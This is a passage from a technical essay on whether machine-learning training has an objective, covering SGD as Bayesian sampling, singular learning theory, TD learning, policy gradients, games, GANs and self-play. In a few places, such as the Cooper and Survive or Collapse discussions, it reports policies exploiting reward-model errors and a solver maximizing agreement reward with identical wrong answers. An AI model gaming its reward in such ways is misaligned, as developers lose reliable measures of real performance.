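Their other main claim is that SGD can move in loops. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 along x and 3 along y, and the noise tends to push x and y up together or down together. After a push to (1, 1), y returns towards zero faster than x, so one unit of time later the parameters are near (0.37, 0.05). The noise pushes the parameters out along the diagonal, and the gradient brings them back close to the x-axis. On average, the parameters therefore circle the minimum, even after their distribution has stopped changing.

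The evidence that this matters in networks is weaker. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network for 100,000 epochs on handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Its parameters showed slow, regular components of movement and stayed correlated over long stretches. Random jitter would not produce this pattern, but a slow drift in one direction could. In their most striking example, the parameters circle a saddle point, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. But the force in that example is not the gradient of any loss, and the noise is isotropic. Their own theorem rules out circling on a real loss when the noise is isotropic. They also acknowledge that practitioners train deep networks for only a few epochs, with discrete steps, so a real run may stop long before any steady state.

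### How often training finds each function

In a second version of the inference view, we train many networks from different random starts and count how often each result appears. This version doesn't follow one run for a long time, so it doesn't depend on hovering.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made this comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images, and stopped each run at the first epoch with no training errors. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different functions. The Bayesian probability of a function is the chance of getting it by drawing parameters at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. Randomly drawn networks would almost never fit the data, so they estimated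 this probability with a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

They took a million samples of each kind. The two sets had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. They found broadly similar agreement with other optimizers, images of clothing and film reviews, but also smaller differences that depended on the optimizer and its settings.

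Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalize well mainly because most of the parameter settings that fit the data compute simple functions. SGD would then add little bias of its own. The result is striking because the shared functions are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, but the test is also easy to pass. They report that each test image has its own, roughly independent chance of being misclassified. Two methods that tended to misclassify the same few images would therefore agree about most functions, even if they differed on harder inputs. Experiments that draw parameters at random without the Gaussian approximation test the same idea more directly.

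This agreement also doesn't support the claim that SGD moves among solutions and spends time near each in proportion to its posterior probability. The runs ended as soon as the network fitted the training data, so the differences between the trained networks came from the random initializations and minibatches.

### How much room a solution has

Both versions give weight to the amount of parameter space around a solution as well as to its loss. Smith and Le (2017) argue in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that this is why minibatch noise pushes SGD towards broad minima. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the best minibatch size rose in proportion to the learning rate. But the penalty on minibatch gradients predicts the same relationship, and when Smith, Dherin and colleagues later tested the two explanations, their results favoured the penalty.

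Breadth is also hard to define when a network's minima form lines or surfaces instead of isolated points. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory handles this by measuring the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that more volume remains at small ε. A single bowl with d parameters has a λ of d/2, so a bowl with two parameters has a λ of 1. In the model with prediction w₁ + 2w₂, the low-loss parameters form a strip around a line. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is only ½.

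With n examples, differences in loss much smaller than 1/n hardly affect the posterior. The relevant volume is therefore about n^(−λ), and the posterior weight of a region is about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy,

nL + λ log n,

and the region with the lowest free energy gets the most weight. (The full formula has smaller terms as well.)

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.010 and a λ of 50, and another has a loss of 0.011 and a λ of 20.

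| Examples | Free energy with loss 0.010, λ = 50 | Free energy with loss 0.011, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 + 576 = 1,576 | 1,100 + 230 = 1,330 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 + 691 = 10,691 | 11,000 + 276 = 11,276 |

With 100,000 examples, the solution with the higher loss has more posterior probability because it occupies more volume in parameter space, but with a million examples the more accurate solution has more. The odds reverse abruptly at around 386,000 examples, going from 100 to 1 in favor of the higher-loss solution to 100 to 1 against it over about 10,000 examples.

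If SGD followed the same rule, a network could keep a simple solution for a long time and then switch suddenly to a more accurate, more complex one. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, looked for this pattern in an agent that searches a small grid for cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The agent first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for the corner, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, its performance improved sharply and its estimated λ rose. However, n in the formula is the number of examples, not the number of training steps over which the agent changed. Elliott and colleagues say the link between the Bayesian transitions and stages in SGD training is conjectural, and other accounts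 in which networks learn simple behaviour first also predict these stages.

### What recent work claims about SGD

Some recent papers make stronger claims. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes SGD as "formally a Gibbs sampler", which draws parameters with probability proportional to e^(−L/T), where the temperature T sets the amount of randomness. It assumes small minibatches and noise that changes slowly across parameter space. Those assumptions are not enough to make SGD a Gibbs sampler, because noise can be the same everywhere and still be much stronger in some directions than in others.

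Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, reject Mandt's assumption of bowl-shaped minima and model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, within a region, SGD settles into a tempered posterior, in which e^(−nL) is raised to some power. The probabilities also depend on which parameters SGD can easily reach. Their derivation assumes large minibatches and replaces noise strengths that vary by direction with a single number. They say their result explains Mingard's findings, but it concerns long runs, and Mingard's runs stopped at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy.

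Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies a process with isotropic noise that stays close to zero loss. For a loss of x⁴y², both axes have zero loss, but the y-axis is surrounded by more low-loss volume (λ is ¼ there and ½ on the x-axis). A heuristic calculation suggests that a process starting on the x-axis wanders until it reaches the y-axis, then stays there. Larsson identifies the likely limiting behaviour for a wide class of losses but doesn't prove that the process converges to it, and the method doesn't immediately extend to other kinds of noise. Larsson writes that there is "a priori little reason" to expect methods like SGD to tend toward solutions surrounded by more low-loss volume, though evidence that they do is growing.

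Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, says that singular learning theory holds exactly for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD, and lists connecting the two as an open problem. In some cases, it is also unclear which quantity to compare. Training often pauses near saddle points, where the usual definition of λ fails because some directions lead to a lower loss.

Limited training time is another obstacle. Without noise, gradient flow never leaves the valley it starts in. With even a little noise and unlimited time, a Langevin process visits every valley and spends time in each in proportion to its posterior probability. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the result can therefore depend on whether the noise goes to zero before or after the time goes to infinity. A real run has some noise and limited time, so neither order of limits describes it exactly.

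### Whose objective is a distribution?

Sampling can look like an alternative to having an objective, but it is also a kind of minimization. Among all distributions over parameters, the one proportional to e^(−L/T) has the lowest value of

(average loss) − T × entropy.

Suppose only two networks are possible, with losses of 0 and 1, and T is 1. A process that always produces the better network has a score of 0. A process that produces it 73% of the time has an average loss of 0.27 and an entropy of 0.58, so its score is −0.31, the lowest possible value.

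With isotropic noise, this is a substantial objective. It contains the stated loss, and the distribution follows the steepest path down it, if we measure distance by how far probability has to move. With realistic noise, Chaudhari and Soatto prove only that their version, with Φ in place of the loss, keeps falling. That makes it a Lyapunov function for the distribution, and almost any random process with a steady state and no memory has one. For example, repeatedly shuffling a deck of cards raises the entropy of the distribution over its orders until all orders are equally likely, but we don't usually call entropy the objective of shuffling.

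The quantity being minimized is a property of the whole collection of possible runs, or of one run observed for an extremely long time. A developer who trains one large model has neither. A single run ends with a single network, which has a loss but no spread. In the example with two networks, a run that ends at a loss of 1 has not failed, since 27% of runs should end there. A statistician who uses Mandt's method to average over many settings wants the distribution, but that objective is the statistician's, and SGD is a tool for reaching it.

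Lowering the learning rate also lowers the temperature, and at zero temperature only the average loss remains in the formula. A defender of the stated loss can therefore treat sampling as noisy minimization. This works less well when many networks have the same loss, because minimization doesn't favour any of them. The inference view predicts how often each will appear, and Mingard's results suggest that these predictions are roughly right on small tasks. If 1% of the networks that fit the data would behave badly on new inputs, a developer could use such a prediction to estimate the risk before training, but she would still have to examine the trained network to find out whether it was one of them.

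## The view that some training has no objective: updates that are not gradients

The views so far differ on which function training lowers. Another view is that some training rules have no objective, because their updates are not the gradient of any function. Noise and step size are not the cause, since the average update can fail to be a gradient even with infinitely small steps, and in reinforcement learning it often does. By contrast, the loops that Chaudhari and Soatto describe in SGD come from noise on top of a true gradient.

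### A test for gradients

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and a training rule gives each a velocity that depends on both. If the rule is gradient descent on a smooth function, each parameter's velocity is the negative of the function's slope with respect to that parameter. Raising y must then change the velocity of x at the same rate as raising x changes the velocity of y, because differentiating a smooth function by x and then by y gives the same result as differentiating by y and then by x.

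With more parameters, this must hold for every pair. The rates form a matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which parameter i's velocity changes as parameter j grows. The rule can follow a gradient only if this matrix is symmetric, meaning that entries in mirror positions across the diagonal are equal. If the velocities vary smoothly and the parameters can take any real values, symmetry also guarantees that the update is the negative gradient of some potential function.

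A rule that fails this test may still descend something. Both rules below fail it, since the two rates are −1 and 1.

| Velocity of x | Velocity of y | Path |
|---|---|---|
| −x − y | x − y | Spirals in to (0, 0) |
| −y | x | Circles (0, 0) forever |

Along the spiral, x² + y² falls at every moment, so it is a Lyapunov function. It is not a potential function, because the spiral's updates are not the gradient of any function. The circling path, which some games between two networks produce, returns to its starting point, so no function can fall all the way round it.

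### Temporal-difference learning

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step later counts 0.9 times as much, and a reward two steps later 0.81 times. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

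Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses this equation to learn before the final outcome is known. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, it makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + η[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ].

The TD update follows only part of the gradient of the squared Bellman error, which is the square of the expected value of the bracket. Both value estimates in the bracket depend on the parameters, but TD differentiates only V(s). Lee and He (2019), in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, explain that an unbiased estimate of the full gradient would need two independent samples of what follows the same state, which are hard to get in most real applications. They describe TD as a gradient step on a loss with a frozen target, r + γV(s′), which the algorithm resets after every step, so the objective changes from step to step.

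Suppose three states follow one another in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A, with γ = 0.9. The agent spends a third of its time in each state, so the average velocity of V(A) is ⅓[ r + 0.9V(B) − V(A) ]. Raising V(B) by 1 therefore raises this velocity by 0.3. Raising V(A) has no effect on the velocity of V(B), because C comes after B. The full matrix is:

| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
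| Velocity of V(A) | −0.33 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Velocity of V(B) | 0 | −0.33 | 0.3 |
| Velocity of V(C) | 0.3 | 0 | −0.33 |

Each 0.3 has a 0 in the mirror position, so no potential function exists. Yet the estimates always get closer to the true values. If a, b and c are the errors in the three estimates, the squared distance a² + b² + c² changes at the rate

−⅔(a² + b² + c²) + 0.6(ab + bc + ca).

Since ab + bc + ca is never larger than a² + b² + c², the distance falls until every error is zero.

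### Gradient splitting

Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, explain why this works. They study estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features, which include the case of a separate number for each state. Their explanation uses the function

f = (1 − γ) × (mean squared error) + (γ/2) × (mean squared change in the error from one state to the next),

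where the errors are measured from the point at which TD comes to rest.

Near that point, the TD velocity can be written as −B times the displacement, and f as the quadratic form with symmetric matrix A. Liu and Olshevsky call an update a gradient splitting of f if B + Bᵀ = 2A, where Bᵀ is B flipped across its diagonal. Mirror entries of B can differ as long as their average equals the corresponding entry in A. In the circle, the mirror entries 0.3 and 0 average to 0.15.

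The table shows the difference when V(A) is too high by 1 and the other two estimates are correct.

| Rule | Velocity of V(A) | Velocity of V(B) | Velocity of V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD | −0.33 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Half the negative gradient of f | −0.33 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Negative gradient of half the mean squared Bellman error | −0.60 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

TD makes V(C) worse, because C comes just before A and its update uses A's erroneous value. The gradient of f splits the same disturbance between both neighbours. But TD and the half-gradient make equal progress towards the true values, and Liu and Olshevsky prove that this is true for any errors. The squared distance to the resting point therefore falls at a rate of exactly 2f, which is 0.67 here.

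Liu and Olshevsky say that TD is, on average, "attempting to minimize" f. Their result guarantees something slightly different, that the squared distance falls at a rate of 2f. It doesn't guarantee that f itself falls along every path.

If the agent instead moves around the circle in either direction with equal probability, every off-diagonal entry becomes 0.15. The matrix is then symmetric, and TD follows the second row of the table exactly. *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (Ollivier, 2018) proves this for all reversible chains, in which the agent makes each move as often as its reverse in the long run. The proof also covers nonlinear estimates such as neural networks. The condition is restrictive because the agent must be able to undo every move. Ollivier says the result mainly makes sense for navigation problems, where the agent chooses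 the next state directly.

### The policy gradient without its outer discount

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The gradient of the expected discounted return is the average over episodes of

Σₜ γᵗ × Q(sₜ, aₜ) × ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π is the probability of the action taken and Q is the expected discounted reward from step t onwards. Discounting enters this formula twice, inside Q and through the outer factor γᵗ.

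*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) notes that practitioners usually leave out the outer factor, γ^t. With γ = 0.99, this factor would give step 500 a weight of only 0.0066, so the agent would learn almost nothing from late steps. But without it, the update is not the gradient of the discounted return.

Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that it need not be the gradient of anything else either. In their example, an agent continues past a first state with probability p and then earns a reward of 1 with probability q. Otherwise it gets nothing. Two separate parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, control p and q through the logistic function. The undiscounted return is pq, and the velocities are

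γp(1 − p)q for θ₁, and pq(1 − q) for θ₂.

The first velocity changes with θ₂ at the rate γp(1 − p)q(1 − q), while the second changes with θ₁ at the rate p(1 − p)q(1 − q). The two rates are equal only if γ = 1, so for any smaller discount factor no objective exists, even within a small region of parameters.

This settles the mathematical question, but the update in the example differs only mildly from a gradient. The parameters move as they would under gradient ascent on pq, except that θ₁'s learning rate is γ times that of θ₂. The return still rises at every moment. Using different learning rates is equivalent to changing how distance is measured, and an update that is not a gradient under one measure of distance can be a gradient under another.

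In a second example, which ends much worse, the agent makes two decisions in every episode and chooses action 1 with the same probability p both times.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | +1 | −1 |
| Second decision | −2, then +100 | +2, then −100 |

With γ = 0, the discounted return counts only the reward from the first decision, so action 1 is better. Action 1 also gives a better undiscounted return, 99 rather than −99. The correct discounted gradient would leave out the second decision and raise p. Without the outer factor, the update counts the second decision in full but still leaves out the 100 that follows it. The first decision pushes the parameter up at a rate of 2p(1 − p), and the second pushes it down at 4p(1 − p). So p falls towards 0, and both returns approach their lowest possible values, −1 and −99. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist with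 discount factors of 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough.

This second example doesn't support the no-objective view. It has only one parameter, and any smooth update of a single parameter is the gradient of some potential function. Here the update is the negative gradient of the discounted return, so training does have an objective, which is to minimize that return. Doing so ruins the agent. The first example improves the agent even though its update has no potential function.

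Nota and Thomas also reviewed the papers behind all eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular code library. All eight algorithms leave out the explicit outer discount, but only one paper points this out. Two papers, on A3C and ACKTR, wrongly call the resulting expression the gradient of the discounted return. A third, on SAC, claims that such updates optimize average reward, but the analysis it cites shows this only under certain conditions. Nota and Thomas consider the claims in three other papers misleading.

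A revision from October 2026 states the limits of the proof. The proof concerns the average update over whole episodes, with exact values of Q and data from the current policy. It doesn't cover updates that reuse old data or add an entropy term, and it doesn't rule out the temporary objectives that methods such as PPO construct for each batch.

### A student that never settles

Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher, is a better example for the no-objective view. In the on-policy version, the student acts, and training reduces the mismatch between its action probabilities and the teacher's in the states it visits. The usual update leaves out how changing the student changes which states it visits, an omission similar to the one with the KL estimates in GRPO. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) proves that this update is not a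 gradient and lists its loss as "does not exist".

If the student has separate parameters for each state, it still converges to the teacher's policy in every state it can reach. It may not converge if training also rewards the student and some states share parameters. In Czarnecki and colleagues' example, the teacher distinguishes two states that the student must treat alike. How strongly the teacher pulls the student depends on how often the student visits one of these states, and training for reward changes how often it visits. As a result, the student's policy oscillates forever. If the parameters return to an earlier setting, no function of them can have decreased at every step.

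Czarnecki and colleagues also show that adding a reward for reaching states where the mismatch is small accounts for the missing effect and makes the update a gradient again. With this change, training converges in the same example. For language models, *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) uses the full policy gradient partly to avoid these instabilities.

### Can a resting point serve as the objective?

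Someone who holds the no-objective view can accept that TD reduces a distance on the circle and still deny that this gives it an objective. As with card shuffling, having a Lyapunov function is not enough. In ordinary gradient descent, the loss comes first and explains where the minimum is, but here we need the resting point to define the squared distance. The squared distance is also not the only quantity that keeps shrinking on the circle, since the largest of the three errors does too. When a student cycles, there is no such distance at all.

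A natural reply is that an objective can be a set of values to reach instead of a function to minimize. The true values in the circle follow from the rewards and the discount factor, so an engineer can define them before choosing a learning rule and check the estimates against them. TD's estimates move closer to these values at every moment and stop changing when they reach them. Many functions may decrease during this process, but they all have their minimum at the true values. TD therefore seems to have an objective in a reasonable sense, even though it is not minimizing a loss.

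The reply works best when each state has its own estimate and the policy stays fixed. With fixed features, TD still converges under standard conditions if the data come from the policy it is evaluating, but usually not to the true values. Lee and He point out that the estimates it converges to don't minimize the squared Bellman error either. Nota and Thomas cite a guarantee that the error of these estimates is at most a fixed multiple, dependent on the discount factor, of the smallest error possible with those features. The learning rule therefore partly determines the target, though the target is still close to one the designers could have chosen.

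With neural networks, TD can diverge, and then training never settles at a resting point. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, identify conditions that prevent this in very wide two-layer networks. They add noise to the updates and penalize large parameters. If the stabilizing effect of these changes outweighs the sensitivity to the moving target, training converges to a unique equilibrium, where the network is the best regularized fit to the targets it generates. The gap between the network's current fit and the best fit to its current targets falls exponentially during training. But the noise and the penalty also shift the equilibrium away from the true values, by an amount the paper bounds.

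For the policy gradient without its outer discount, the reply works when the policy has separate parameters for each state. Leaving out the factor changes how much weight each state gets, but not which actions the update favours there, so the discounted return still rises if the steps are small. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the return converges to its best possible value in this case, assuming exact average updates and that every state can be a starting state. When states share parameters, as in neural networks, the best updates for different states can conflict, and the weights determine which prevail. For this case the paper proves only that the updates repeatedly come close to a point where the true gradient is small, and closer as the discount factor approaches 1.

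*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) gives another version of the reply. It treats the update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, on the grounds that practitioners rarely want to maximize the discounted return. That aim is plausible, but the example that ends at −99 shows that the update can lower the undiscounted return.

The reply fails for the cycling student because its policy never converges to the teacher's or to any other. Czarnecki and colleagues note that researchers often force such runs to converge by lowering the learning rate or stopping early, which can hide the problem. The final policy then depends on when the schedule halted the cycle.

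## Training against a moving target: adversaries, self-play and changing rewards

Training can also lack a single objective because it involves several learners, each with its own. In the simplest example, one player controls x and tries to lower xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. Both follow their own gradients and update at the same time:

x ← x − ηy

y ← y + ηx

The pair circles the origin forever if the steps are infinitely small, but spirals outwards if they are finite. After a step, the squared distance from the origin is (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)², which equals (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps.

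Each player moves in the best direction given the other's current position, but training moves steadily away from the origin, which is the only equilibrium (a point where neither player can gain by moving alone). Adding the two losses, xy and −xy, doesn't produce a joint objective because their sum is always zero.

### Pull and rotation

The xy game fails the symmetry test for gradients because the mirror entries in its matrix of rates are 1 and −1. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) splits the matrix of any game into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, whose mirror entries are negatives of each other. The xy game's matrix is entirely antisymmetric. The earlier inward spiral, with velocities −x − y and x − y, combines a symmetric pull towards the origin, (−x, −y), with an antisymmetric rotation around it, (−y, x).

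If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and the joint update follows the gradient of one function even though the players have different losses. With losses x² + xy for one player and y² + xy for the other, that function is x² + xy + y². If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, Letcher and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian. Training with infinitely small steps then conserves a quantity, which is ½(x² + y²) in the xy game.

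Most games are neither potential games nor Hamiltonian games, and *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that in general a game is not even the sum of one of each. The Jacobian of the updates splits into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part at every point, but a Jacobian can be antisymmetric everywhere only if the updates are linear in the parameters. A game that was such a sum would therefore have the same rotation everywhere, which is unlikely when the players are neural networks.

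The best-known game of this kind is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Letcher and colleagues say that GANs have no single objective and that the two losses are poor guides to image quality. A generator's loss can rise because the discriminator has improved, even while the images are getting better. They propose adding a term to the updates so that, instead of circling a central point, the updates move towards it. In a GAN trained to reproduce 16 clusters of points, ordinary simultaneous updates failed completely, while the adjusted updates converged quickly.

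### What finite steps add

Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, extend Barrett and Dherin's modified loss to games. When the players have opposite losses and update simultaneously, each player's modified loss gains a penalty on that player's own squared gradient and a bonus for a larger gradient of the opponent's. In the xy game, the modified loss for x is

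xy + (η/4)y² − (η/4)x².

The player that controls x can't change y², so only the last term matters, and it pushes x away from zero. The same happens to y. The modified flow predicts 148-fold growth over the 1,000 steps, close to the actual 145.

The order of the updates matters as much as their size. If y is updated second, using the new x, the point (x, y) stays on an ellipse where x² − ηxy + y² is constant. With η = 0.1, the point's distance from the origin varies by only about 5%.

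Drift can also make a stable equilibrium unstable. Suppose the players in the xy game also pay small penalties, 0.02x² and 0.02y². With infinitely small steps they spiral in to the origin, but with simultaneous steps they spiral out once the learning rate η exceeds about 0.08. Gradient descent on a single loss with the same curvature, 0.04, would be stable at learning rates up to 50. Rosca and colleagues found that cancelling the harmful drift terms greatly improved GANs trained with simultaneous updates.

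The view that training minimizes an unstated loss is harder to defend for some two-player games. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023) note in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* that when the players' losses are neither opposite nor identical, the correction often isn't a gradient, so the players have no fixed modified losses. The paper instead constructs modified losses for each step, but these depend on the parameters at the start of that step. A common version of GAN training has losses of this kind.

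### Self-play as a sequence of objectives

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write that self-play "poses and masters a sequence of objectives" instead of optimizing one fixed in advance. Any fixed opponent defines an objective, which is to score as well as possible against it. Self-play replaces the opponent each time the agent improves, so the objective changes too.

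In some games, improving on one of these objectives improves all of them. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if every agent has a rating and its score against an opponent is the difference between their ratings. Whichever opponent it faces, the agent can improve its score only by raising its rating, so the rating is a fixed objective behind the changing ones. The same is true if the chance of winning is an increasing function of the rating difference, as in the Elo system for chess. Changing opponents is still useful, because the agent soon learns almost nothing from a weak opponent. Under a standard Elo-type curve, raising the rating slightly improves the chance of winning 38 times as much against an equal opponent as against one five units weaker.

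Rock-paper-scissors has no such rating. Balduzzi and colleagues study a smooth version, the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc and (v₁, v₂) scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against (w₁, w₂). If the disc has radius 1, the best reply to an agent on the edge lies a quarter-turn clockwise from it. Suppose each new agent is the best reply to the last:

| Agent | Position, clockwise from agent 1 | Score against the previous agent | Score against agent 1 |
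|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 180° | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 270° | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 360° | 1 | 0 |

Each agent beats its predecessor by the largest possible margin, but the fifth is identical to the first, so the first beats the fourth. If each agent is produced by a small gradient step instead of a best reply, the update is that of the xy game, running clockwise.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In the cyclic game, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over all opponents, so beating the last opponent is reliable evidence of progress only to the extent that the transitive part dominates.

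### Language models that train against themselves

Developers now use self-play to train language models. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. The two sides' rewards always add up to zero, so the model's total expected reward is zero whatever its parameters. The update is still nonzero because it raises each side's reward as if the other side were fixed. Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, while imitating expert games raised it to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues report that self-play kept improving the model while training against fixed opponents failed.

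Other systems split a model into a proposer, which sets problems, and a solver, which answers them. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the solver maximizes its expected reward on the current pool of problems, and the proposer maximizes the solver's failure rate. Each objective depends on the other role's behaviour, and the pool changes as well.

The solver had to predict what a Python program prints. It was rewarded either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its other 15 answers to the same problem. Training was run with and without a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The model's accuracy before training was about 0.14.

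| Solver's reward | Final accuracy with the filter | Final accuracy without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the real output | 0.71 | 0.002 to 0.006 |
| Agreeing with its other answers | 0.67 | 0.002 to 0.007 |

In the bottom-right cell, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer 16 times, which earns the maximum reward. The objective in this run was agreement, and training came close to maximizing it. When real outputs determined the reward, training failed because the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output varied between runs. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested was enough without the filter, but this applies only to the Python task. In a small artificial language where every program has one definite output, the solver rewarded for real outputs stayed near its starting accuracy even without the filter.

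*R-Diverse* (2026) reports that when training encourages variety only within each batch, the question generator can cycle back to earlier kinds of question in later iterations.

### Targets that move within reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training data change whenever the policy does, but the objective can stay fixed. REINFORCE follows the gradient of the probability of a correct answer, and that probability is a fixed function of the parameters even though the sampled answers keep changing. The target moves when it includes the learner's own estimates, as in TD learning, or when the reward changes.

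*A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that with neural networks, one TD update changes both the estimate and the value it is moving towards, which can produce a runaway target. Many algorithms therefore compute the target with a separate copy of the network, called a target network, which they replace at intervals or move slowly towards the current network.

Between replacements of the copy, training minimizes an ordinary loss, but minimizing each loss in turn does not guarantee that the network's values converge. Suppose a network with one parameter w gives state A the value w and state B the value 2w, all rewards are zero, and the discount factor is 0.9. Training uses only moves from A to B. If the copy's parameter is c, the loss is ½(1.8c − w)², and training takes w to 1.8c. Copying w then makes the next target larger. Starting from 1, w reaches about 357 after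 ten rounds, although the true values are zero and training minimized every loss. If B's value were w/2 instead, each round would multiply w by 0.45, and w would converge to zero, the correct value.

*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023) makes the same separation in its proofs. It bounds the parameters' distance from the final resting point by the sum of their distance from the current loss's minimum and that minimum's distance from the resting point.

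A reward model is a network that scores answers, and a policy trained against a fixed one can learn to exploit its errors. In *Cooper* (2025), Hong, Yan and colleagues therefore retrain the reward model at every step. A rule-based checker picks out a correct answer, another language model rewrites it into a wrong one, and the reward model learns to score the correct one higher. The algorithm also resets the reference model in the KL penalty to the current policy at each iteration, so both parts of the stated objective change. They report better results than with a fixed reward model, although the average gain they highlight is only 0.54%, for a small Qwen model.

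The gain was larger in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), where adapting the reward model between rounds raised robots' success rates by 8% to 12% compared with a fixed one, using the same amount of data and policy training. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps its judge frozen to avoid a moving target for the policy and to make clear that any improvement comes from the stated reward. If the judge is retrained, the reward can rise because the policy has improved or because the judge now scores the same outputs higher.

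### Is there a fixed target behind the moving one?

Someone who thinks training always has an objective can reply that the real target in these cases is an equilibrium, or an agent that no opponent can exploit. Exploitability, the most that any opponent could win against an agent, is a fixed function of the agent's parameters. In a transitive game it equals the highest possible rating minus the agent's own, so every improvement from self-play lowers it. In the disc game it equals the agent's distance from the centre. All five agents in the table have the maximum exploitability of 1, and small gradient steps from inside the disc increase it until the agent reaches the edge, so self-play moves away from low exploitability there even if low exploitability is what the designers want.

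An unexploitable agent may not be all they want, either. The one at the centre of the disc ties with everyone, even an opponent that always plays the equivalent of rock. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore try to improve the population of agents rather than any single agent. Their preferred method trains each strong agent against the opponents it already beats or ties with. In two games about dividing limited resources, this method outperformed self-play and two other population methods.

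Another version of the reply relies on averaging, since the average position around the circle in the xy game is the origin. Letcher and colleagues cite a general guarantee that time averages of gradient descent reach coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain on average by committing to one fixed strategy. This condition is weaker than ordinary equilibrium, and developers usually deploy the last network rather than the average of a run. Letcher and colleagues also note that games between neural networks need not have an ordinary equilibrium.

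The reply works better when one player adapts much faster than the other. If y must stay between −1 and 1 and always reaches its best value before x moves, then x faces the loss |x|, which is lowest at zero. Adversarial training of classifiers can work this way. An attacker alters each input slightly to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier trains on the altered inputs. If the attacker always finds the worst alteration, the classifier is lowering its worst-case loss, which is a single function of its parameters. In practice attackers search only briefly, so the classifier trains on an approximation of that loss.

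A fixed outer objective can also guide self-play. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. For each unsolved statement, a proposer wrote a simpler related problem for the solver to practise on. They estimate, from curves fitted to their runs, that this method would eventually solve 7% more of the statements than reinforcement learning alone. The share of statements the solver could prove within eight attempts also rose steadily and, unlike the running total of statements solved, that share could have fallen.

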